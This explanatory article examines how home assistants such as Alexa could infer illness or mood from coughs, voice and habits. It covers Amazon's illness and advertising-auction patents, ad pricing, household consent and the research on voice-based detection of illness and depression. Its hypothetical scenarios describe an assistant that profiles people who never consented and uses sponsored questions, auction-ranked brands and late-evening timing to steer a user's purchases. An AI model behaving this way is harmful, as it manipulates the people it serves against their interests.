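# Commercial use of health and mood inferences by home assistants

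## How a home assistant hears, infers and sells

A home assistant is software that carries out spoken requests through a speaker, screen or television. Amazon's Alexa, sold in the Echo speaker since 2014, is one example; Google and Apple make others. A patent Amazon obtained in 2018 includes an imagined conversation, which *Will Soon Amazon's Alexa Diagnose You And Buy Medicines?* (ICT&health, 2018) reprints. A woman coughs, tells Alexa that she is hungry, and sniffles. Alexa offers a recipe for chicken soup. When she declines, Alexa says it will find something else, then offers as an aside to order cough drops with one-hour delivery. She accepts with thanks and receives an order confirmation by e-mail.

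The patent is titled *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users*. Patent Leaderboard's *Huafeng Jin* dates the grant to 9 October 2018 and lists Jin and Shuo Wang as the inventors. Companies patent many things they never build, so although the conversation is evidence of what Amazon's inventors thought possible and worth protecting, it is not evidence that an Echo has ever sold cough drops this way.

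The woman asked about food, and the assistant inferred from her cough that she was ill. Her illness was an *incidental finding*, something a system learns about a person while doing another task. It was also an *ambient inference*, a conclusion about a person drawn from signals in the home that the person did not give for that purpose, since she did not cough to inform anyone. She also had an *unstated need*, because she wanted relief for her throat but had not asked the assistant for it.

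### From a sound to a sale

An Echo's microphones are always on. A program on the device compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, usually "Alexa". Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* says the device doesn't store audio or send it to the company's servers until it finds a match or someone presses a button. The device then starts streaming a recording to the servers. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the recording includes a fraction of a second of audio from before the wake word and ends when the system classifies the exchange as finished. Meanwhile, a more powerful check on the servers confirms the wake word or stops the stream.

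On that description, a cough reaches the servers only if the device is recording at the time. The woman in the patent coughs just after the wake word, so the recording includes her cough. If she had coughed an hour earlier in the next room, the servers would have received nothing. The device can also start recording by mistake, for example when the detector confuses a name such as Alex with the wake word. Follow Up Mode lets the device accept a further request without a new wake word. Amazon switches this mode on for people who join Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant that runs on generative AI, and says the system sometimes mistakes a remark to somebody else in the room for a request.

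Some Echo devices also let owners set a cough or a snore to trigger a Routine, a set of automatic actions, during hours they choose. Amazon says this feature neither stores audio nor sends it to the cloud. An owner who sets up such a Routine has chosen to have coughs detected, which the hungry woman had not.

Software turns the recording into a transcript. For the patent's request, the transcript would probably contain only a plain remark about hunger, while the recording would also contain the cough. Both come with metadata, which is information about a request other than its content, such as the hour, the device and the person whose voice it matched. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) uses the umbrella term "Alexa Interactions", which includes the user's voice, the assistant's replies, information from linked services and "sensory data" from the devices.

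Next, a model infers a label from the recording, the transcript or the metadata. In the patent, this label is a machine-readable *status tag*, such as "sore throat", which is sent with the request and helps determine what the speaker plays. The system then picks one of several candidate replies and speaks it. The choice matters more in speech than on a screen, because a web page can show twenty brands of cough drops side by side, while a speaker can comfortably name only one or two. Ordering takes little effort, since Alexa permits purchases by default, using the account's usual payment and delivery settings. The owner can require a spoken code or turn voice purchasing off.

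A user can delete recordings and transcripts, or tell Amazon not to save recordings, in which case transcripts last 30 days after the user's last interaction in a chat. Amazon may still keep records of the actions Alexa took and the products the user searched for. The woman could therefore delete the recording of her cough, but Amazon might still have a record of her order for cough drops, which reveals nearly as much. When Amazon announced its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, it also told customers that what they share with Alexa on an Echo informs their shopping on Amazon, and vice versa.

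### Words, voice and habits

People can reveal illness or mood to a home assistant through their words, the sound of their voice, or the pattern of their requests, and they have much more control over some of these than others.

The simplest way for a home assistant to learn about a user's health or mood is from what the user says. Someone who tells Alexa that she feels sad can get a reply that programmers wrote in advance, as VentureBeat described. She knows what she has disclosed, but may be surprised by how it is used later. A father who asks how long a fever lasts wants an answer, and has not said that he wants offers.

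According to research described in Scientific American's *The Sound of Your Voice May Diagnose Disease*, many mental and physical conditions can make people slur their words, lengthen sounds or speak more nasally, and some may make the voice creak or jitter only very briefly. People have little control over such changes and may not notice them. Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that detecting emotion in audio from a distance was hard and that his team would start with frustration.

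A home assistant can infer health or mood from habits without recording a voice. Suppose a household asks for a pharmacy's opening hours, then for a humidifier, then for quiet music at four in the morning. Anyone who read the log would suspect a cold, though no request mentions one. Connected lights and thermostats add to the log, since Amazon may retain their usage history, and BetaNews' *Alexa+ is now available to everyone in the US, free with Prime* describes an assistant that can monitor activity patterns and notify users of unusual behaviour in the home. A rule against analysing voices would therefore still allow inferences from habits, and a speaker could react immediately to a cough even if it were barred from keeping logs.

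### How advertisers buy a listener's attention

An *impression* is one showing of an advertisement to one person or, on a speaker, one playing of it. Sellers of advertising often quote a *CPM*, the price of a thousand impressions (M is the Roman numeral for 1,000). At a CPM of $20, each playing costs two cents. A platform commonly fills a slot by *auction* in the instant between a request and the response. Each advertiser submits a *bid*, the amount it will pay, and the platform awards the slot to the highest bidder, often after adjusting the bids for how likely people are to respond to each advertisement.

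If a maker of cough drops earns *m* dollars of profit on each sale, and playing its advertisement once raises the chance of a sale by *p*, each playing is worth *p* × *m* dollars. The most the maker can bid without losing money is a CPM (price per thousand playings) of 1,000 × *p* × *m*. With a profit of $2 per sale, that limit is $2 if a thousand playings produce one extra sale, and $20 if a hundred do. Advertisers will therefore pay for anything that helps them separate likely buyers from everyone else, which they call targeting.

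*Contextual advertising* chooses an advertisement using only the current request or conversation, such as one for saucepans after a request for a recipe. *Behavioural advertising* uses a stored profile of a person's past activity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave an example on an earnings call summarised by Amazon (2026): advertisers can use Amazon's shopping, browsing and streaming signals to reach particular Netflix viewers. Contextual advertising can still depend on an inference about someone's health, although it is usually considered less intrusive because it needs no stored profile. An offer of cough drops ten seconds after a cough depends on such an inference, even if it uses only the current conversation.

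Many buyers leave the bidding to a demand-side platform, which Medianews' *Amazon Ads* (2026) defines as a system for buying advertising space automatically. In the simplified mode of Amazon's platform, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget and the advertisement, and can leave the targeting to Amazon, according to Digiday's *Amazon's Ads nears $20 billion in Q3* (2026). If the inputs included a status tag, software instructed to maximise sales could learn to show cough-drop advertisements to people with colds without the manufacturer asking for them. This example is hypothetical, and Digiday describes no such input. Rijo's *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside* (2026) reports that the simplified mode also leaves audio advertisements out of its default steps.

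The advertising industry has not yet agreed on what it is buying when an assistant speaks an advertisement. Unlike a link on a page, a spoken sentence produces no clicks to count. In *Amazon's latest ad format offers a glimpse of advertising's agentic future*, one executive told Digiday that clients will not spend on conversational advertisements until some metric replaces the click.

### What the maker can earn

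Amazon sells the device, advertising and a subscription called Alexa+. The subscription costs $19.99 a month in the United States and comes at no extra charge with Prime, the company's membership scheme, according to Amazon (2026). Amazon also makes money from the goods that customers order. When it owns the goods, it keeps the retail margin, which is the difference between what it paid for them and what the customer pays. When another merchant sells them through Amazon's store, Amazon takes a commission. *SEGMENT INFORMATION*, a note to Amazon's accounts, reports these commissions on the same line as related fulfilment and shipping fees.

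One packet of cough drops could bring in several of these kinds of revenue at once. A brand might pay for the mention, an outside merchant might pay commission on the sale, and the one-hour delivery might give the household a reason to keep its Prime membership. A company that earned money only from subscriptions would gain from the offer only as far as it pleased the woman, while a company that earns commission gains when she buys, and generally gains more when she buys something more expensive.

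It also matters whether the sentence counts as an advertisement. Amazon lets users opt out of interest-based advertisements on Alexa, but warns that they may still receive personalised recommendations. If no brand had paid for the mention, an offer of cough drops might well count as a recommendation, and the woman's opt-out would not cover it.

By late 2026 Amazon's assistant and its advertising business had both grown large. Amazon made Alexa+ generally available in the United States in early February (Modern Retail, *Amazon says customers make three times more purchases on Alexa+*). It has since launched the assistant in the United Kingdom, elsewhere in Europe, Canada and Australia, and in August it made Alexa+ free on eligible Fire TV devices in the United States, with or without Prime (Mehta, 2026, *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free*). Rijo reports that Amazon's advertising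 revenue was $78.0 billion in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, up from $2.95 billion in 2016. The quarterly figures that Medianews lists add up to the same total, with advertising at about 9.7% of Amazon's sales in the latest quarter. That revenue comes from sponsored, display and video advertising across the whole company, so it doesn't show how much Amazon makes from Echo devices. General chatbots have begun to carry advertisements too. OpenAI has tested them in ChatGPT since February 2026 and, according to Digiday, projects $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for the year.

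### Whose cough it is

Under Alexa's terms, the adult who holds the Amazon account accepts them for everyone else who uses Alexa on that account. A partner, a lodger or an elderly parent may never have read them. Moz Thomas, a director at Amazon Prime, told Modern Retail that Alexa is "built for the whole household, not just one person". An assistant designed this way can detect signs of a cold in anyone who lives there.

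Alexa can tell residents apart if they have created a voice ID, an acoustic model of one person's voice. Without one, a system that detects a cough might be able to link it only to an account, not to a person. A visitor's cough could then affect what the assistant later suggests to the account holder. Similarly, an emailed confirmation could reveal to the account holder a purchase that an adult daughter wanted to keep private.

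Amazon offers a separate mode for children, Amazon Kids, which turns off voice purchasing. It applies when a parent has turned it on for the device or when Alexa recognises the child's voice. Amazon warns that recognition can fail and that the parental controls then do not apply, so a coughing child may get the adult assistant. Guests have the least control, because they have no account or settings and may not know there is a speaker in the room.

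In its terms, Amazon advises people who do not want it to use sensitive personal data not to share that data with Alexa. People can follow this advice for what they choose to say, but not for involuntary sounds such as coughs.

### One offer in two versions

Two systems could offer the woman cough drops in identical words. The first chooses a packet based on price and her past purchases, and no brand has paid for the mention. If she says no, it does not raise the subject again. Whatever she answers, it then discards its conclusion that she is ill.

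In the second version, the status tag goes into an auction. The assistant names the winning brand, although an equivalent packet costs half as much. The system then adds the tag to the woman's profile and uses it to make further offers of vitamins and sleeping aids. It learns to make these offers late in the evening, when she is tired and seldom compares prices.

In both versions, she hears the same sentence, the cough drops arrive within the hour, and Amazon may profit. *Monetizing an inference* means using it to earn revenue, through an advertisement, a sale, a commission or a price, so even the first version counts if Amazon makes money on the cough drops. Revenue alone therefore doesn't distinguish help from exploitation. The question is when serving an unstated need becomes making money from the inference in a way that works against her, and whether the paid ranking, the higher price,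 the stored tag or the choice of moment has that effect.

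## Amazon's patents on voice-based advertising

Amazon filed *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users* (US patent 10,096,319) in March 2017. The example of the coughing woman, with its recipe and delivery, comes from the specification, the part of a patent where inventors describe their idea and give examples. The numbered claims determine what the owner can legally stop others from doing. In this patent, the main claims describe a process that uses tags, scores and "targeting criteria" and ends before any purchase.

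Amazon also owns US patent 10,714,081, on auctioning an assistant's next sentence to advertisers. Together with the illness patent, it covers most of the steps between detecting a user's cough and presenting an offer that an advertiser paid for.

### Three tags from one sentence

Claim 1 of the illness patent covers a speaker that infers three things from a single utterance. It detects from the background noise that several people are present and creates a "multiple user audience" tag. It runs a signal-processing algorithm on the voice, determines that the user's physical status is abnormal, selects "sore throat" and creates a second tag. It uses another algorithm to determine that the user is excited and creates a third tag. The speaker sends the tags and the voice data to a server, which selects audio for the speaker to play. The audio's targeting criteria, the conditions a listener must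 meet to receive it, must include all three tags.

This claim is narrow. It would not cover a rival's speaker that detected a sore throat in a calm person who lived alone. It probably would not cover the conversation with the coughing woman either, since nothing in that conversation suggests that she has company or is excited.

Claim 4 is much broader. It covers a method that determines a "real-time user status" from someone's voice, generates a tag and uses it to find at least two candidate pieces of audio. The system scores each candidate using its targeting criteria, then plays the one with the higher score. Claim 17 covers a device that does the same. Neither claim specifies what the score measures. The wording would allow a score for how well the audio suits a person with a sore throat, and it seems to allow one that also counts how much an advertiser has offered to pay.

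In claim 1, the speaker creates the tags inside the home, but this does little for the household's privacy because the speaker then sends both the tags and the voice data to the server. None of the three independent claims includes a step in which the system tells the user what it has concluded, asks permission to use that conclusion, or deletes the tag afterwards.

### What the system would listen for

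The system needs a baseline of normal speech to identify abnormal speech. According to The Western Journal's *Amazon Patent Reveals Alexa Will Read Your Emotions To Sell Products*, the device would analyse a user's speech patterns during set-up and treat later departures from them as abnormal. *Amazon Files New Patent to Detect Emotions*, by the law firm Klemchuk, reports that the system could also adapt as it learned a user's emotions. A visitor who had never set up the device would presumably have no baseline, so the system would have to compare her speech with that of people in general or make no inference.

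The specification, as The Western Journal quotes it, lists joy, anger, sorrow, sadness, fear, disgust, boredom and stress, and allows for other emotions. The physical conditions include sore throats, colds, sleepiness and thyroid issues.

The inventors, Jin and Wang, justify these inferences as timely. *Amazon Files for Patent to Detect User Illness and Emotional State* quotes them on "transient characteristics" that help to select content for a particular moment and "may not be relevant later". That description fits a sore throat, but not a thyroid disorder, which can last for years, or an accent, which the system would also try to identify. In one example from the specification, a user with a Chinese accent asks for the news and gets an offer of a Chinese-language news subscription for $50. Biometric Update's *Emotion and accent voice recognition capabilities patented by Amazon concern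 privacy experts* reported that privacy experts worried about discriminatory advertising.

How long a tag lasts depends partly on what the system attaches it to, and accounts of the patent differ on this. Transcend Media Service's *Amazon's Accent Recognition Technology Could Tell the Government Where You're From* (2018) describes tags on the user's data file, which suggests a lasting profile. The specification, as quoted by ICT&health, refers to "a data file of the voice input", which suggests a label on one recording. In that case, Amazon could delete the tag with the recording, though the main claims do not require it to.

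The same passage explains how an advertiser could use a tag. A "sore throat" tag makes audio aimed at people with sore throats eligible to play, and audio aimed at sleepy people works the same way. The system could combine the tag with the user's age, location and browsing history. According to the specification, as quoted in Sturman's *Amazon secures a patent to further utilise Alexa to support patients*, a user's current condition may help to provide "highly targeted audio content, such as audio advertisements or promotions".

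Marketers wanted this kind of information. Senior marketing executives interviewed for The Conversation's *Shhhh, they're listening* expected voice profiling to be part of their dealings with customers within about a decade. It appealed partly because existing profiles go out of date, mix up several users of one device, and rely on people who lie, whereas a cough is a current signal from the person speaking.

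### The cough-drop conversation, step by step

The woman says "Alexa", coughs, says that she is hungry, and sniffles. The recording is the voice data that claim 4 begins with. The system would then determine her status and generate a tag without her noticing.

Alexa asks the woman whether she would like a recipe for chicken soup. Jin and Wang call this an optional "follow-up inquiry" and tie it to her remark about hunger. The question would suit a cold equally well, and MacSurfer's *Alexa Wants to Know How You're Feeling Today* treats her sniffle as the reason for it. The article also notes that such a question could be "associated with particular advertisers", such as the restaurant chain Panera, which might want to promote its soups. To the woman, it would sound like an ordinary reply to what she had said.

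She says no, thanks. Alexa replies that it can find her something else, then asks if she wants to order cough drops with one-hour delivery. The tag must have led to this offer, because nothing she said relates to cough drops. In claim 4, the offer corresponds to the higher-scoring candidate, and the last step is the speaker playing it. Jin and Wang list such "presentation of unsolicited content to users" among the uses of their system.

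The woman says that would be awesome and thanks Alexa for asking. Alexa promises to e-mail a confirmation. In the version in GearBrain's *Amazon wants Alexa to spot signs of illness*, it ends with "Feel better!" This is the closest Alexa comes to telling her it has inferred that she is ill, and it says this after she has agreed to buy.

Alexa never mentions a brand or a price. The woman agrees only to buy cough drops, and the system determines which packet she gets and what it costs. Amazon's patent applicants wrote the conversation, so her gratitude illustrates how they hoped a customer would react and is no evidence that customers would react that way.

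### An auction inside a conversation

The auction patent, *Dynamic voice assistant interaction* (Miller, Loritsch and Tucker, 2020), begins with a user making almost the same request, "Alexa, I'm hungry", but without a cough. Amazon filed the application on 7 March 2016, a year before the illness patent, and the US patent office granted it on 14 July 2020.

In one example, McDonald's may want to advertise, so the assistant asks, "are you hungry for fast food?" to find out whether the user is worth advertising to. The system counts the user's reply, "I guess", as a yes and invites advertisers to bid for the next slot in the conversation. McDonald's wins, and the assistant tells the user about a McDonald's with all-day breakfast three blocks away, then offers directions and sends them to the user's phone. Sometimes the advertiser would supply the assistant's opening question.

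A bid request can include the user's earlier answers, an identifier, location, the time of day, purchase history and voice data. Each bid includes an amount, a content category and often the text for the assistant to speak. The highest bid wins unless it fails a relevance threshold, in which case the system considers the next one. The threshold screens out an expensive restaurant when the user wants a burger, and it can exclude businesses the user has said they dislike. It can also exclude competitors of an advertiser the user has already heard from, which helps that advertiser but may leave the user with a worse choice.

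The price of a slot rises as the user reveals more. The system raises its estimate of the user's interest when the user answers yes to a follow-up question and lowers it when the user answers no. The next bid request reflects the new estimate. Miller and colleagues describe price floors, the lowest bids the system will accept. In one example, the floor is $1 at the start of a conversation and $1.25 later. In another, McDonald's wins a $1 slot, learns that the user wants fast food, and must pay $1.50 for the next slot. A third slot has a floor of $4, and McDonald's gets the chance to buy it before anyone else can bid.

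If each figure is the price of one playing, these floors are very high. A dollar per playing is a CPM (price per thousand playings) of $1,000. A cough drop maker earning $2 a packet would break even at a $1 floor only if the advertisement raised the chance of a sale by 50 percentage points, and could never break even at $4. Miller and colleagues give no basis for the numbers, which probably just illustrate a rising scale.

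The auction could also determine the answer to a direct question. If a user asks which fine-dining restaurants are within a mile, the request is already so specific that a follow-up question would add little, so the system holds an auction at once and the winner supplies the reply. In the inventors' example, the assistant names only the restaurant that paid, Miller's, and says that it has four and a half stars and is open now.

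Unlike the main claims of the illness patent, all three independent claims of the auction patent require the assistant to indicate aloud that an advertisement is coming. The description suggests a tone, or a different voice for the advertisement. This safeguard is limited because, in claim 1, an advertiser's winning bid pays for a question. The assistant asks it, the user answers, and the system adjusts its estimate of the user's interest and requests new bids. The claim lists the notice of an advertisement only after these steps, and it does not require the assistant to disclose that the question is sponsored.

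### The two patents together

Amazon's illness patent and its earlier auction patent fit together closely and share wording. The illness patent says a user's condition "may facilitate the ability to provide highly targeted audio content", and the auction patent says the same of "Increased specificity of user intent". Whoever drafted the illness patent seems to have reused the earlier sentence, replacing the user's intentions with her health and mood. Neither patent describes an auction for the attention of someone whose voice suggests illness. That possibility is an inference from reading the two together.

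In a combined system, when the woman coughs and asks about food, the speaker would generate a "sore throat" tag and include it in the bid request with her location and purchase history. Makers of cough drops, throat sprays and soup would become candidate advertisers. One of them would pay for a follow-up question, and Alexa would ask whether her throat is bothering her. If she said yes, her estimated interest and the price floor would both go up. After a tone, Alexa would offer her the winning advertiser's cough drops.

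The follow-up question would let the system check its inference, which neither patent achieves alone. An inference from a cough may be wrong, and an advertiser that pays for wrong inferences wastes money. A question about her throat is easy to ask and sounds considerate, and her answer replaces the system's guess with her own statement. If Amazon's rules protected inferences about health but not statements about health, the information would also lose its protection once she answered.

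In the auction patent's main example, the price rises because of what the user chooses to say, but if the auction also used a status tag, the price could rise because of a sound she couldn't help making.

### Similar filings

Like Amazon, Google considered coughs. *Hey, Alexa, What Can You Hear?* (Maheshwari, 2018) describes a patent application in which the company proposed inferring a person's mood from voice volume, breathing rate and crying, and a medical condition from coughing and sneezing. The application concerned personalising content while respecting users' privacy. In its example, the system would recommend a film based on a T-shirt on the floor of a closet and the user's browsing history.

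Amazon filed another patent application for a "voice sniffer algorithm", which would detect words such as "love" and "dislike". A diagram showed two friends on a phone call, after which one received an offer for the San Diego Zoo and the other an advertisement for a wine club. Because the system would react to words, it could infer that someone likes wine but would miss a cold that nobody mentioned. It would, however, monitor a conversation between two people who were not talking to an assistant.

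Advertising targeted by people's speech predates both Amazon patents. In *System and method for delivering targeted advertisements*, an application from VoiceBox Technologies, Freeman and Kennewick (2014) proposed using "cognitive models" to help choose advertisements for whoever had just spoken, then tracking what the person did next. Spotify's patent, *Audio advertising interaction with voice interactive devices* (Chen, Showkat and colleagues, 2023), is about how users interact with audio advertisements on voice devices.

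Companies have also patented voice analysis for purposes other than advertising. *User interface customization based on speaker characteristics* (Weinstein and Moreno, 2022) describes a Google system that estimates a speaker's characteristics and adapts a device's interface to suit them. *Natural language understanding using voice characteristics* (Deshpande and Liang, 2022), a later Amazon patent, describes using features of the voice to work out what a person means. The same analysis can improve an assistant or help to sell things, so evidence that a company analyses voices does not establish its purpose.

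### What the patents are evidence of

The US patent office examines whether an invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a specialist, and whether the application describes it well enough for a specialist to make it. The applicant does not have to build a product or run a trial showing that the invention can detect a cold from a voice. A patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from using the invention, and the owner may use it, license it or leave it unused.

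The illness patent shows that by March 2017, people at Amazon had worked out how an inference about illness could select audio advertising. A company can build a system without patenting it, so the lack of a patent on the combined auction would not rule out that someone at Amazon had tried one.

In April 2018, six months before the patent office granted the illness patent, Amazon told Maheshwari that it filed "forward-looking patent applications" that "do not necessarily reflect current developments to products and services". It also said that it did "not use customers' voice recordings for targeted advertising". Google told her that it did not use "raw audio" to infer moods or medical conditions.

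Both denials are narrow. Amazon's covers recordings, but not transcripts or tags that software has already derived from them. It also covers only targeted advertising. Infopackets' *Amazon Patent Eavesdrops, Targets User Ads* pointed out that Amazon had not mentioned product recommendations. As with Alexa's advertising opt-out, this could leave room for an unsponsored offer of cough drops. Amazon could therefore have sold the woman her cough drops without contradicting its statement. The gaps don't show that either company was using them, because press offices often write short statements without thinking through every case.

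Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether it ever built the system in the illness patent, but it did work on detecting emotion from voices. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon working on wrist device that could detect human emotion* (2019) describes a project code-named Dylan, based on internal documents and an anonymous source. A beta test was under way, though the source did not make clear whether it involved the hardware, the emotion-detecting software or both. Amazon declined to comment.

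In August 2020 Amazon announced Halo, a wearable band and app. Its Tone feature analysed the energy and positivity in a customer's voice, and Amazon presented it as a way for people to understand how they sounded to others. *Amazon Claims 'Halo' Device Will Monitor User's Voice for 'Emotional Well-Being'* (2020), from the privacy group EPIC, criticised the algorithms as opaque and unproven. Within four years of filing the illness patent, Amazon was offering customers a product that inferred emotion from speech, although people who used Tone wanted to know how they sounded, unlike the woman in the kitchen, who wanted dinner.

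Part of the auction patent has also reached the market. Miller and colleagues had proposed advertisements that people could answer aloud, including to make a purchase. An Amazon Ads case study describes a campaign for Milk-Bone dog biscuits in which listeners could say "Alexa, add to cart" during an audio advertisement to put the biscuits in their Amazon basket. This requires a spoken command, however, and coughing during the advertisement does not trigger an order.

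## How well a voice reveals a cold or a mood

The voice-based advertising described in Amazon's patents depends on software that can detect a sore throat or a bad mood from speech. Researchers have tested whether programs can detect colds, COVID-19, tuberculosis and depression this way. The programs are usually more accurate than guessing, but many do much worse with new speakers or microphones than they did in early tests.

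### From a sound to a label

A cold physically changes the voice. *Conversational speech for respiratory triage in primary care* (Ravi and Noufi, 2026) describes how swelling in the nose and throat shifts the resonances of speech, inflammation of the larynx roughens the voice, and an infection in the lungs weakens the breath that supports it.

A *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories, needs the voice recording converted to numbers. In the older method, engineers choose acoustic features to measure, such as pitch, loudness, the length of pauses and the steadiness of the voice. In the newer method, a neural network already trained on a large amount of speech turns the recording into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that usually have no simple meaning individually. *HPP-Voice* (2025) compared the two methods using recordings of 6,760 adults counting to 30.

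Ravi and Noufi used the older method. Their software computed 412 numbers from each patient's speech and passed them to a small neural network, which produced a score between 0 and 1. Patients were flagged as ill if their score was above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the *sensitivity*, the share of ill people who are flagged, but reduces the *specificity*, the share of well people who are not. Ravi and Noufi chose the threshold that maximised the sum of the two, but a company selling cough drops would have no particular reason to choose the same one.

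Researchers often report a classifier's *AUC* (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen ill person higher than a randomly chosen well person. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

A classifier that compares people with the average speaker may keep flagging those who sound hoarse every day. It helps to compare each person with their own earlier recordings, as Amazon's illness patent proposes. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) explains that this holds age, sex, anatomy and habitual voice quality fixed. It reviews work on COPD, a chronic lung disease, in which software detected flare-ups from speech with 75% accuracy in one group of 40 patients and 84% in another of 50. A home assistant is well placed to collect earlier recordings for comparison because it hears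 the same few people for years, provided it can tell them apart.

### Coughs and their causes

Detecting a cough is much easier than identifying its cause. Almost anyone can recognise a cough, so developers can label thousands of examples by ear. Echo Routines that respond to coughs only have to detect them. Training a classifier to identify the cause requires recordings from people whose illness has been established by a doctor or a laboratory test, and different illnesses can produce similar coughs. *Survey on biomarkers in human vocalizations* (2024) lists asthma, pneumonia, tuberculosis, bronchitis, colds and heart failure among the conditions that researchers have studied through cough sounds. People also cough for reasons other than illness, such as swallowing a crumb, so the woman in the patent may not have been ill.

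In 2017, the year Amazon filed the illness patent, the Interspeech conference held a competition to detect colds from speech. Schuller, Steidl and colleagues supplied the recordings, which are described in *The INTERSPEECH 2017 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (2017). They recorded 630 people in quiet rooms reading stories aloud, giving voice commands and talking about things like their last weekend. Speakers rated their own illness from 0 to 7, and the organisers counted only ratings near the top of the scale as colds. The healthy group therefore included people with milder colds, who might well have wanted products such as cough drops.

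The organisers' best system scored 71.0%. This is the average of the share of cold recordings and the share of healthy recordings that it classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. The result is somewhat inflated, because the organisers tried 20 versions and set the best test score as the one for competitors to beat. On an earlier set of recordings, the same combination of methods scored 65.2%, though it had less data to learn from. The 2024 survey cites a result above 90% on what appear to be the same recordings, which is so much higher that it needs independent confirmation.

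In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found 93 papers that reported promising results for detecting COVID-19 from sound, 44 of them with performance above 0.90. They then ran a much larger study as part of the UK government's pandemic response. In it, 67,842 people with laboratory test results recorded a spoken sentence, some sharp breaths out and some deliberate coughs. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846.

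Much of that accuracy came from how the volunteers were recruited. Most people in the national testing programme had sought a test because they had symptoms, so symptoms and infection were far more closely linked among the volunteers than in the general population. A classifier could do well just by detecting that someone sounded ill. When Coppock and colleagues matched infected and uninfected people by age, gender and reported symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.619. In their simulated test on the general population, the audio classifier scored 0.733, while a program using only reported symptoms and demographic details scored 0.757. Combining the two raised the score only to 0.787.

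This was a poor result for public health, since asking people about their symptoms is simpler than analysing their voices. It is less discouraging for a company selling cough drops, which wants to know whether someone has a cough or sore throat from any cause. Matching by symptoms removed that information. The study is good evidence that COVID-19 is hard to distinguish from similar illnesses by sound alone, but it does not show that software cannot detect when someone is unwell.

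### New microphones and ordinary conversation

Classifiers can also learn to detect differences in recording equipment instead of signs of illness. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* describes a competition in which every recording with a low sample rate came from someone with COVID-19, because the organisers had changed their collection rules partway through. A program could have classified those recordings correctly by checking only the sample rate. *Sounds of COVID-19* reports that apparent accuracy rose when researchers deliberately introduced biases into their data.

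In *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect tuberculosis in one collection of coughs and tested them on others. The best AUC within a collection was 0.76, but the AUC on other collections often fell below 0.6. Sharing a device or collection made recordings more alike than sharing a disease status did. In one collection that covered several countries, a model gave high scores to people from countries where many participants had tuberculosis, whether or not they had it themselves. Among people without the disease, a country's tuberculosis rate accounted for 95% of the variation in average scores between countries.

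Amazon could reduce part of this problem by training on recordings from all the speakers it makes. When Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on recordings from three devices instead of one, it generally did better on a fourth. Some acoustic measures also hold up fairly well across devices. *Advancing vocal biomarkers and voice AI in healthcare* reports that phones, tablets and background noise altered a standard measure of voice quality, but the readings remained highly correlated with those from laboratory equipment. Recordings would still vary with the room and the person's distance from the device.

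Ravi and Noufi's study comes closest to the conditions of a home assistant, because their patients were simply talking to a doctor. Ravi and Noufi work for Amplifier Health, a company with an interest in voice analysis, and used recordings of 514,377 visits to US clinics. Half of the recordings contained less than 28 seconds of the patient's speech. Their best classifier separated acute respiratory illness from other acute complaints with a sensitivity of 72%, a specificity of 64% and an AUC of 0.745. It performed equally well in cities that were not in its training data. Since everyone in the comparison had some complaint, distinguishing people with colds from healthy people at home might be easier, but Ravi and Noufi did not test this.

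Identifying a particular infection was harder. The influenza classifier had an AUC of 0.658, while a prediction based only on the month of the visit reached 0.753. About 4.7% of the acute respiratory visits were for influenza, and at that rate only 7% of the patients the classifier flagged would have it. A company selling cold remedies could therefore get some of the benefit of targeting by advertising more in January, without analysing anyone's voice.

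A developer could also use generative AI to check whether someone sounds ill, without first building a cold detector. An *audio language model* takes a recording and a written question and generates an answer in words. *RA-QA* (2026) tests two general models of this kind, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, on questions about respiratory recordings, without extra training on such sounds. A fluent answer can still be wrong, so a company would have to measure the model's error rate as it would for an ordinary classifier.

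### Depression

Depression can slow speech, lengthen pauses and reduce variation in pitch, according to *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial program on people who had spent at least 25 seconds answering the question "How was your day?" Three of the five authors worked for the program's maker. Measured against a standard questionnaire, the program had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%, excluding the fifth of recordings for which it gave no clear answer.

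Of the people the program flagged, 69% had questionnaire scores that indicated moderate to severe depression. But just over 45% of all participants had such scores, and Mazur and colleagues put the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6%. If the program had the same sensitivity and specificity in a population with that rate, only about 20% of the people it flagged would be depressed. The questionnaire is also imperfect, with a sensitivity and specificity of 88%.

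Some studies report far higher accuracy, which can happen when a model is tested on people whose speech was also in its training data. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the same model twice on interviews from a collection of 189 people, using the same amount of speech each time. The model classified 97.65% of the test clips correctly when its training data included other clips of the test speakers, but only 58.74% when all the test speakers were new to it. In 91% of cases, the more accurate version could also identify which of the 38 test speakers was talking. This suggests that it had largely learned whose voice went with which label.

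Each person in the study gave one interview and had one label, so a model that recognised the voice could simply repeat the label. A home assistant also usually hears familiar voices, but because people's moods change, recognising a woman's voice does not help it tell whether she feels worse than she did last week.

### Whether a voice reveals a feeling

Researchers can check a label of depression against a questionnaire or a clinical interview. A passing emotion, such as the excitement in claim 1 of Amazon's illness patent, is harder to check. Researchers may ask actors to perform emotions or listeners to label recordings. A classifier trained on listeners' labels predicts what people would hear in a voice, which may differ from what the speaker feels. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) emphasises that the value of a voice measure depends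 on how researchers define the state they want to detect, as well as on how accurately they predict it.

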